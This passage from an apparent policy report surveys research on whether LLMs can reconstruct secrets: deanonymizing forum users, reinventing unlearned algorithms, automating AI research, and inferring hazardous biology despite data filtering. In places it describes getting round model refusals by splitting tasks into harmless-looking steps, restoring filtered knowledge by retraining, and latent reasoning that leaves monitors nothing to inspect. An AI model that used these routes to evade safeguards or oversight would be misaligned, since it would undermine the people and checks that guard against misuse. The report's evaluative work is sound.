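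*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used much larger and messier records. The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names and other direct identifiers, they gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

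In a second experiment, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their system summarised each person's writing, shortlisted the 100 most similar accounts, and had one model choose a match and another check it. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, the system found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. The shortlisting step alone found 4.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from models reasoning about the candidates. An adaptation of the Netflix algorithm found 0.1 per cent, but this is a weak baseline because the original was designed for ratings rather than forum posts.

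They also showed that users were easier to match when they had left more fragments. In a harder test, which matched users across film forums, the share of users found at 90 per cent precision rose from 3.1 per cent for people who had discussed one film in both places to 48.1 per cent for people who had discussed ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users had probably revealed more than most people do, since everyone in the Hacker News experiments had chosen to link their identity publicly. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with Google searches that the company had anonymised under EU rules. They built profiles of 98,501 named people from public sources, tried to find their searches, and had Google check the suspected matches. They identified about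 93 people (0.094 per cent), at a cost of about €105 each. The results probably differ largely because Google had removed many clues from the records and some of the people may not have been in the sample at all.

### How a test can mislead

A model may answer from memory rather than from the documents. Rollings and Oard's questions came from Wikipedia, which language models are trained on extensively. Lermen and colleagues suspect that their models had also been trained on Hacker News, but found that more reasoning effort raised the share of accounts identified from 36.0 to 45.1 per cent, so memory was probably not the whole explanation. To check for memory, an evaluator can first ask the question without any documents. If the model already knows the answer, the new document adds nothing for that model, but the secret is less safe than its holder thought. For practice tests on old secrets,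 the evaluator should use a model whose training ended before the secret came out or, at much greater expense, one trained without the relevant material.

The test model may also be weaker than the one an adversary will use. The InferLink and Hacker News studies used models from 2025, so their success rates may understate what newer models can do. Refusals can also hide a model's ability. In InferLink, an instruction to protect privacy cut GPT-5's success at finding an unnamed person from 85 per cent to zero. An adversary could leave out that instruction, or split the task into harmless-looking steps, as an earlier researcher did to get past a model's safeguards. The evaluator should use the strongest model available, with search tools, a generous budget and no refusals, and repeat the test when better models appear.

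Confident wrong answers can make a model look more capable than it is. In Al Ameen's study, answers that models backed with an exact quotation were right only 49 to 73 per cent of the time. Even when the answer was right, the quotation often did not support it. Independent checking found adequate support for 35 of 54 of these correct answers from the best model and 3 of 98 from the worst.

Wrong answers matter most when the public record answers few of the questions. Suppose it answers 100 of 10,000, and the model gets 50 of those right. If the model also gives false answers to 2 per cent of the other 9,900, it makes 198 errors, and only about a fifth of its answers are right. Lermen and colleagues did better when they simulated very rare matches. Even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision.

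d'Entremont and colleagues reduced the risk of fooling themselves by verifying matches and by fixing an acceptable rate of 0.47 per cent in advance. Their overall result was below that limit, although one region exceeded it. Counting every uncertain match as correct would have put the overall result above the limit under some assumptions.

People who know the secret can also reveal it through the way they design the test. Al Ameen wrote rules for the analysis software after seeing which planted facts it had missed, and the software then recovered 188 of 235. When another model restated the same facts in unfamiliar wording, the unchanged software recovered 38 of 233. A question such as "Does the lab use method X?" reveals far more than "How did the lab cut its costs?" Choosing the documents for the model can reveal just as much, because an adversary has to find the three relevant papers among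 thousands. In a fair test, one person writes down the secret and the marking rules. Another person, who doesn't know the secret, writes the prompts and lets the model search the whole public record. The marker should not know which answers came from runs with the new document.

### From naming people to finding methods

In 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* suggested that models might one day combine data to infer a military strategy or a business secret, and called for further analysis of the risk. The identification studies support part of that warning. They show that models can cheaply search large amounts of text, notice weak clues and combine them, so anyone keeping a secret can no longer assume that people will lack the time to look.

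But naming a person is easier than inferring a technical method. The person already exists and usually has a public profile, and one matching employer or publication can confirm the answer. An unpublished training method is not on any list of candidates, so the model has to invent it. Several methods may fit the same clues, and the rival would still have to test them. Published information may also be insufficient to infer the missing step. A success rate of 67 per cent on forum users therefore gives no estimate of the chance that a model will work out a lab's method.

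Identifying researchers can still help a rival get started. Lermen and colleagues' agent correctly named 9 of 33 scientists from redacted interviews about their research, as far as the team could verify. A rival could use the same approach to learn who is working on a secret project, then read everything those people have published. A lab should give more weight to experiments in which models try to reinvent algorithms when judging whether the rival could then work out the method itself.

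## Whether models can rebuild AI research insights, and how soon

To test whether a model can reinvent a known method, researchers first have to keep it from recalling that method. Training a new model without the relevant material is too expensive, so Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning, which is extra training that suppresses one piece of a finished model's knowledge. They posted the study in April 2026 and have since revised it.

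### Reinventing forgotten algorithms

The team chose 20 basic algorithms from computer science, including Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest route through a network, and Strassen's, which multiplies tables of numbers with fewer multiplications than the textbook method. They tested three small models that anyone can download: two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4.

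To make a model forget an algorithm, the team asked it questions about the algorithm and rewarded readable answers that revealed no knowledge of it. A separate model judged that 90 to 96 per cent of each retrained model's answers to test questions revealed no such knowledge. The team then set programming tasks with a time limit that only the target algorithm, or one about as fast, could meet. The model could run code, and after each failure a second copy of it suggested what had gone wrong. It had 128 attempts at each algorithm with no hint, 128 with a general hint about the approach, and 128 with a step-by-step explanation. The average success rates were as follows.

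| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

These averages combine very different results for different algorithms. Without hints, the two reasoning models (the first and third in the table) rebuilt Huffman coding, a way of compressing files, in more than nine attempts out of ten. But for nine of the 20 algorithms, including Strassen's, no model ever succeeded. Difficulty explains much of this variation. By a programming site's ratings, the models rebuilt 11 of the 12 algorithms at the second and third levels of difficulty and none of the six at higher levels.

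The effect of hints matters most to someone guarding a secret. A general hint, roughly what a rival might pick up from a conference talk, raised average success by only 5 to 9 percentage points, while the step-by-step explanation raised it by 38 to 42 points. Gemma never rebuilt Strassen's algorithm with a general hint, but succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts once it had the steps. However, on Bellman-Ford, another route-finding algorithm, a general hint raised the weakest model's success rate from zero to 84 per cent. A lab therefore can't assume that describing its approach vaguely is safe.

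Zhao and colleagues also measured how much four reasoning models, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters, rely on memory. They left the models' knowledge intact but stopped them from writing the algorithm's name. Success fell by 23 points on average, apparently because the name had been helping the models recall the method. A lab's unpublished technique has no well-known name to recall, so scores on ordinary programming tests overstate how well a model could reconstruct that technique.

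The team treats its recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, since unlearning may leave traces of the algorithm behind. The tasks also revealed more than a rival would normally know. One specified how fast a shortest-path algorithm had to be, which implied that such an algorithm exists. But the rates may also be too low, because unlearning did some general damage that could have caused some of the failures. It cut Gemma's average score on a mathematics contest from 82 to 68 per cent. These models are also far smaller than the best ones of late 2026, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a leading lab's model could reinvent today, though it is good evidence about hints and memory.

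### Agents that devise training methods

Stronger models with time to experiment produce new training methods. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, gave agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro a standard method for training a language model by trial and error, and had them improve it. The agents proposed a change, drawing on published papers when available, then coded it, trained a small model with it, studied the results and tried again.

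The best of 63 variants raised the small model's weighted average on six sets of math problems from 47.8 to 52.5. On the 2025 AIME, a contest for American school students, the model solved 13 of 30 problems, up from 8, with 32 tries at each. Every training run used only eight graphics processors.

Some of that gain is probably luck, because the team picked the winner using the same average that it reports, and the best of 64 noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. The winner also did slightly worse than the original method on two of the six sets. The small model had 1.5 billion parameters, and a method that helps at that size may not help a large one. Still, a rival who had read a lab's papers would have to turn loose ideas into a working method, and the agents did much of that work.

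Earlier agents were better at generating ideas than at choosing among them. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-5 and a smaller open model on ten past machine-learning competitions. The agents' solutions were more novel than those of human medallists but performed worse. In *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent using OpenAI's o4-mini beat the best human result on two of eight open problems, both times by about 0.1%.

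Yu and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise a good idea. The task was to say whether reviewers had scored each of 100 papers submitted to a leading AI conference above a threshold. GPT-5 was right 53 per cent of the time, human researchers 65 per cent, and a small model trained on past reviews 72 per cent. A rival with 20 candidate methods could use a model like that to decide which to test first.

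By late 2026 the leading labs reported that their models were doing a good deal of research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought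 it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

These figures come from models working inside a lab, with access to its code, data and unpublished results, so they don't measure how well a model could infer another lab's methods from outside. But they suggest that a well-equipped rival can test far more candidate methods than it could a year ago, and testing is the part of reconstruction that takes the most resources.

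Anthropic evidently worries about this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR also found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which gives competitors some idea of where to look.

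Computer security offers a closer example of a model rebuilding a technical secret from a public piece. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 study of fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned them into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. A fix shows where the flaw is, so it is more like a step-by-step hint than a general one. An attacker can also check an answer by running it, while someone who guesses a training method may need weeks of computing to check the guess.

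### Two disputes over who found it

When a model produces a result that someone else had found but not published, outsiders can rarely tell whether the model worked it out itself. Two disputes in 2026 show why.

On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, but the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

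Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI's denial concerns documents and prompts, while Buckmaster complains that the company heard about the work, which would take only a remark passed on at a seminar. A tip about where to look would have been valuable, because 10,000 agents running for 88 hours amount to as much as 880,000 hours of work, or 440 working years. But Bhushan and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported substantial progress by an internal model on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. With such a model, the company might well have tried a famous problem without a tip.

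The other dispute concerns the CRISPR-like enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to Hunt's report for CNN. The Copenhagen team had shared unpublished work with Claude, but Mestre, a former researcher there, thought it less likely that anyone had copied that work than that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

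An auditor could check some of this. Training records would show whether the model had learned from a particular conversation, and access logs would show whether an employee had opened it, but no log would show what someone had heard in casual conversation. The company could also run the agents again without human guidance and count how often they find the same result. Frequent success would show that the agents could have found it alone, though not that they did so the first time.

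The person who held the secret loses their lead in every case, but the precaution that would have protected it depends on how it got out. If the prompts gave it away, researchers should stop typing unpublished results into other companies' models. If the model found the answer unaided, that precaution would not have helped. If a rumour of the result was enough to reproduce it, the holder needed to hide that the result existed at all. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect: once one lab has made a breakthrough, others know that it is possible and put their own effort into it.

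### How much of a lab's lead is technique

A secret method is worth guarding only if methods make much difference. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much they matter using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its developer, its release date and the computing used to train it. They counted improvement over time across all developers' models, for the same amount of computing, as shared progress. When one company's models consistently did better than others of the same date and computing, they attributed the difference to the company's own technique.

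Companies' own techniques explained between 14 and 34 per cent of the differences in scores, depending on which models the analysis included. They mattered least for the best models, where computing power accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The computing power behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5.

Technique mattered much more for small, cheap models. Microsoft's models did as well as small developers' models trained with 60 times as much computing, while DeepSeek's did as well as those trained with 2.3 times as much. The measure covers everything a company does well, including collecting good data and training on the output of stronger models, so little of Microsoft's advantage may come from secrets that someone could write down. Within the same company, the most efficient tenth of models also got at least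 41 times as much from their computing as the least efficient tenth.

The study can't show how long a secret lasts, because it treats each company's advantage as constant over the whole period. If a lab had a trick to itself for six months and then everyone adopted it, the calculation would spread the benefit over the other categories.

The value of an insight also depends on how much computing power its owner has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it estimates between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the switch from an older design to the transformer. The other, known as Chinchilla scaling, was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs grow. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design in a tiny run, and 26 times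 as efficient in a run 30 times larger. The 88 per cent figure is less certain because it extrapolates from small experiments to runs at least 100,000 times larger.

So a small group that reconstructs such a method may gain little from it, while a rival with a large data centre gains a lot. Google's researchers published both insights, the two most valuable, so the historical record doesn't show how long they would have stayed secret.

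### How far open models lag

People often judge how long AI secrets last by how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its index of general capability. In May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months. Later that year it reported longer lags on narrower tests, about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months for cyberattack skills. Because these tests measure different things, the longer lags don't show that the general lag has grown.

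The true gap may be wider than the general index suggests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, puts the gap on Epoch AI's index at three to seven months since early 2025. It cautions that such tests run models in simple set-ups rather than with the coding tools they were trained to use.

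Whichever figure is right, a lag in capability can differ from how long a secret lasts. Suppose a lab discovers a method in January and releases a model that uses it in July. A rival works out the method in October, spends three months on training and releases an equally good model the following January. The published lag is six months, but the lab had the method to itself for nine, and outsiders had no product to study for the first six.

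A developer with too little computing power can also remain behind after a secret gets out. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. A developer with so much less to spend could know all of Anthropic's methods and still be unable to match its models.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, shrinks a follower's lag without exposing the secret, because it copies the stronger model's abilities but doesn't reveal how that model acquired them. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces the computing a follower needs severalfold, and reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. A follower can also learn the method itself by hiring a lab's researchers or hearing them gossip. The lag reflects all of these effects, and nobody has separated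 out the part due to reconstruction.

A few cases come closer to showing how soon others can rebuild an advance. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. But everyone could see what these products did, and people remember these cases partly because the copying succeeded. A training trick that leaves no trace in the product might stay secret much longer, and if nobody has rediscovered it, it won't appear in any list of examples.

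### What a secret is worth in months

The figure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a halving of the computing needed for a given result every eight months, leads to a general formula for a technique's head start over rivals who rely on ordinary progress:

head start = halving time × log₂(old computing ÷ new computing)

For example, if a technique cuts the required compute by a third, the ratio of old to new compute is 1.5. The base-2 logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.58, so a halving time of eight months gives a head start of 4.7 months. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the eight-month figure, estimates that the transformer contributed the equivalent of almost two years of progress, and Chinchilla scaling 8 to 16 months.

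That study's data end in 2023, and more recent estimates disagree widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling prices of open models to estimate that efficiency triples each year, a halving every 7.6 months. The 7.5-fold shared gain that Mertens and colleagues found took about 20 months, or a halving about every seven months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year, or a halving every six months.

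Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a faster best guess of tenfold a year, or a halving every 3.6 months. Ho's 80 per cent range is twofold to fiftyfold a year, which means a halving time between 12 months and about two months. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, is at the fast end, with a halving every two months. The governance paper *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a similar spread of published estimates, from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

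The choice makes a large difference to what a technique is worth, shown here in months of head start.

| Estimate | Halving time | Saves a third | Saves half | Saves nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to 2023 | 8 | 4.7 | 8 | 27 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 7.6 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 25 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 12 |
| MIRI | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 7 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up progress, meaning how fast the computing needed to reach a level of ability falls once some model has reached it. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily improve on those. A lab whose methods are already efficient should therefore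 not expect the computing needed to match its models to halve every two months.

Better data are another complication, because the progress they bring doesn't reach everyone automatically. Ho thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner, more specialised or machine-written training data. A rival can read that a lab filters its data carefully, and a model might guess how, but the rival must still build or buy the data.

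For a decision made today, the right figure is probably between two and eight months. Ho's 3.6 months is reasonable to plan with, but it is an informed guess based on evidence Ho calls shoddy. At that rate, a technique that cuts computing by a third equals about two months of progress, which is less than the three months Epoch AI uses as an example length for a training run.

### How long before someone else finds it

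The head start measures the size of an advantage, not how long it lasts. If a lab keeps improving its other methods as fast as its rivals do, a secret that halves the computing it needs can keep it ahead until someone else finds the technique or something better replaces it.

If a rival has the same chance p of finding a lab's insight each month, the chance that the lab still has it to itself after n months is (1 − p)ⁿ.

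| Monthly chance of rediscovery | Still exclusive after 6 months | Still exclusive after 12 months | Time until even odds of rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 13.5 months |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 6.6 months |
| 20% | 26% | 7% | 3.1 months |
| 40% | 5% | 0.2% | 1.4 months |

Nobody has measured p, the monthly chance that a secret is rebuilt. If the seven months it took to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2 were typical, p would be a little over 9 per cent, but AlphaFold 2 was famous and the team copying it had no AI agents to help. p should be lower for a secret that doesn't show in the product and higher for one that several labs are already looking for.

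The more rivals a lab has, the sooner one of them is likely to find its technique. A single rival with a 3 per cent chance each month would take nearly two years to reach even odds of finding it. With five such rivals working independently, the combined monthly chance is 14 per cent, and the odds are even after about four and a half months. If AI tools double each rival's monthly chance to 6 per cent, that falls to a little over two months. METR's finding that Anthropic works twice as fast does not prove that rediscovery is twice as likely, but a lab would be unwise to assume that only its own discoveries will speed up. Rivals are also not really independent. They read the same papers and hire from the same pool of people, so one revealing talk can raise all of their chances at once.

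A secret also loses its value if something better replaces the technique. If the chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent a month and the chance of replacement is 5 per cent a month, the secret has a 14.5 per cent chance of losing its value each month. The chance that it has lost its value then reaches 50 per cent after 4.4 months, compared with 6.6 months from rediscovery alone.

A lab can use these numbers to check whether a precaution will be ready in time. If reaching one of RAND's higher security levels would take a year, and the monthly chance of rediscovery is 10 per cent, there is a 72 per cent chance that a rival will find the technique before the protection is in place. The protection may still be worthwhile for the secrets the lab will have by then.

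## Whether withholding pieces keeps dangerous scientific knowledge out of reach

A lab that loses an algorithmic insight usually loses it to a rival with engineers and a data centre, and its lead shrinks by some months. Someone with far fewer resources can do harm with a hazardous insight, and the person governments worry about may be an amateur. A single success could kill a great many people, so even a low success rate can be dangerous. If 1,000 people each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of making a working weapon, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent.

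Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, and lacking any one of them is enough to fail. Suppose someone has a 20 per cent chance of working out a method, a 1 per cent chance of getting the material and a 30 per cent chance of doing the work properly. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of success is 6 in 10,000. If a model raises the chance of working out the method to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to 24 in 10,000. Cutting the chance of getting the material to 0.1 per cent would then lower it to 2.4 in 10,000. The value of withholding information therefore depends heavily on the other obstacles, which differ a good deal between nuclear and biological weapons.

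### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only open sources. The laboratory wanted to test how well secrecy protected the bomb, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

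They read what scientists had published since 1945 on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors, along with unclassified reports in the laboratory's library. They also had help with computing. All of them held security clearances, because any design they produced would be classified from the moment they created it. The laboratory kept them away from its weapons designers and let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression.

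The team finished a design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Nobody built it, but James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Their bomb would have been too big for a missile but would have fit on a truck.

The leakage rate for bomb design was evidently high by the mid-1960s, since the three physicists could deduce a workable design from public sources. But they were unusually good. Frank ranked them in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also knew from the start that a bomb could work, which the Manhattan Project had not known.

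The experiment's report also estimated that a small country would have to spend about $60 million, in dollars of the time, to build a reactor and the plants to produce plutonium. Running them would take about $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. Three physicists' salaries were trivial by comparison, so secrecy about the design was protecting the cheapest part of the project.

When the Energy Department released the reports, it removed the bibliography and all discussion of the public works that the team had used. Anyone could read those works, but the list identifies the few that mattered in an enormous literature, which makes it an expert compilation in Quist's sense. Withholding it was reasonable, but probably protects less now than it did in 1967, because a model can search the same literature for a reader who doesn't know where to begin.

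### Facts that no document states

An AI developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. Under the mosaic theory, this could fail because the remaining documents may still imply what the developer removed.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the possibility with harmless facts. They gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on roughly 5,000 statements about each. A typical statement gave the distance from the hidden city to a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement identifies the hidden city. One distance places it on a circle around the known city, a second narrows it to at most two places, and a third is usually enough to identify it.

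After this training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and a typical food, without seeing the statements again or writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models trained on individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could give the rule connecting them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both.

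The results were unreliable, though, and the models never learned some of the rules. A hazardous method would also be much harder to infer than the name of a city. The training included thousands of similar statements about each hidden city, while clues to a dangerous technique would be few, varied and scattered among trillions of words. The model also only had to connect a code name to Paris, a place it had already read about many times. If a developer had filtered out a method, the model would have no knowledge of that method to connect the clues to.

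Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain data they see in later training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) looked at whether models can join two separately known facts without writing down the steps. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, calls recent tests by Ryan Greenblatt a notable update on such work. A typical question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. When answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of the two-fact questions and 34 per cent of the three-fact questions right.

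Combining three familiar facts is much easier than deriving a laboratory method. A model's ability to make inferences without writing out its reasoning matters most to people who monitor models, because it leaves them no reasoning to inspect. Someone who only wants an answer has no reason to stop the model from reasoning in writing or searching the web, and with these it can combine far more information.

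### What filtering removes

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text they had filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology. Models of this size are small by current standards.

A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords. The strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in the final phase. A weaker filter used a second program to review the flagged documents in the final phase and removed only 5 per cent of documents there, so much of what the keywords caught was harmless. The whole process added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training.

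The filtered models scored much lower on the sensitive topics. On the harder of two tests, where they could not compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this training for 10,000 steps, over ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. This durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

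The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but easy with the abstract of the right paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, blocked answers from the supplied text. However, no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

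O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the paper themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing when one abstract contains the answer, but less so when the answer is spread across twenty papers, because a novice would want a model to find and combine them. The experiment did not test that. Its questions also measured knowledge of facts, which is only a stand-in for the ability to help someone do harm.

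According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading labs already do some basic filtering, but removing whole documents can throw away a lot of good text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes labelling as the main obstacle, because nobody can reliably identify the harmful passages in such large training sets. An alternative is to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training and then delete that part. One such method still worked when the labels had caught only half of the harmful text.

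The return of the ability can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the sensitive material, then letting it consult a separate database of that material when it works for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

### Trials with novices

A model's ability to help an unskilled person do something dangerous matters more than whether it has dangerous knowledge. Two studies published in February 2026 reached very different conclusions about whether models give such help, mainly because one took place at a computer and the other in a laboratory.

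*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Accuracy was still low. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts it at about 5 per cent without models and 17 per cent with them, a ratio nearer to 3.4. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little trouble with the models' safeguards.

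The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received training only in safety and how to use a language model.

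Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Partial progress was more informative. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the group with models than in the group without. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4-fold but could not rule out no benefit. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

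Benchmarks had suggested a much greater risk. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's authors.

One explanation is that novices mainly lack hands-on practice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined Hong and colleagues' Active Site trial and found that the models had often given bad advice.

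They looked at a stage where participants had to choose the right components before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models as having requested the right components, but many had also requested wrong ones. Participants' notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent that the original count implied.

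The 41 per cent may overstate how much correct planning helps, because people who planned correctly were probably more careful at the bench too. Still, it is evidence that some of the failures were due to the models rather than the novices' bench skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

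Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience offers less protection than people have assumed. They distinguish routine techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They think the simplest routes to harm mainly require routine techniques. The trial gives some reason to doubt their argument, since over 90 per cent of the participants failed to complete the core tasks. But the participants had only eight weeks, and someone determined to do harm could practise for a year.

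Automation may also reduce the need for practice. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build the lab, prepare its supplies and deal with breakdowns. The demonstrations did not involve living cells, and Turner notes that they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

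### Tiered access to biological data

Some biological models learn from genetic sequences or proteins instead of ordinary text, and leaving material out of their training clearly affects how they perform. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The model then did poorly on human viruses, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* also reports. But *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2's predictions about human viruses improved after some of the paper's researchers trained it further on the kind of data its developers had left out.

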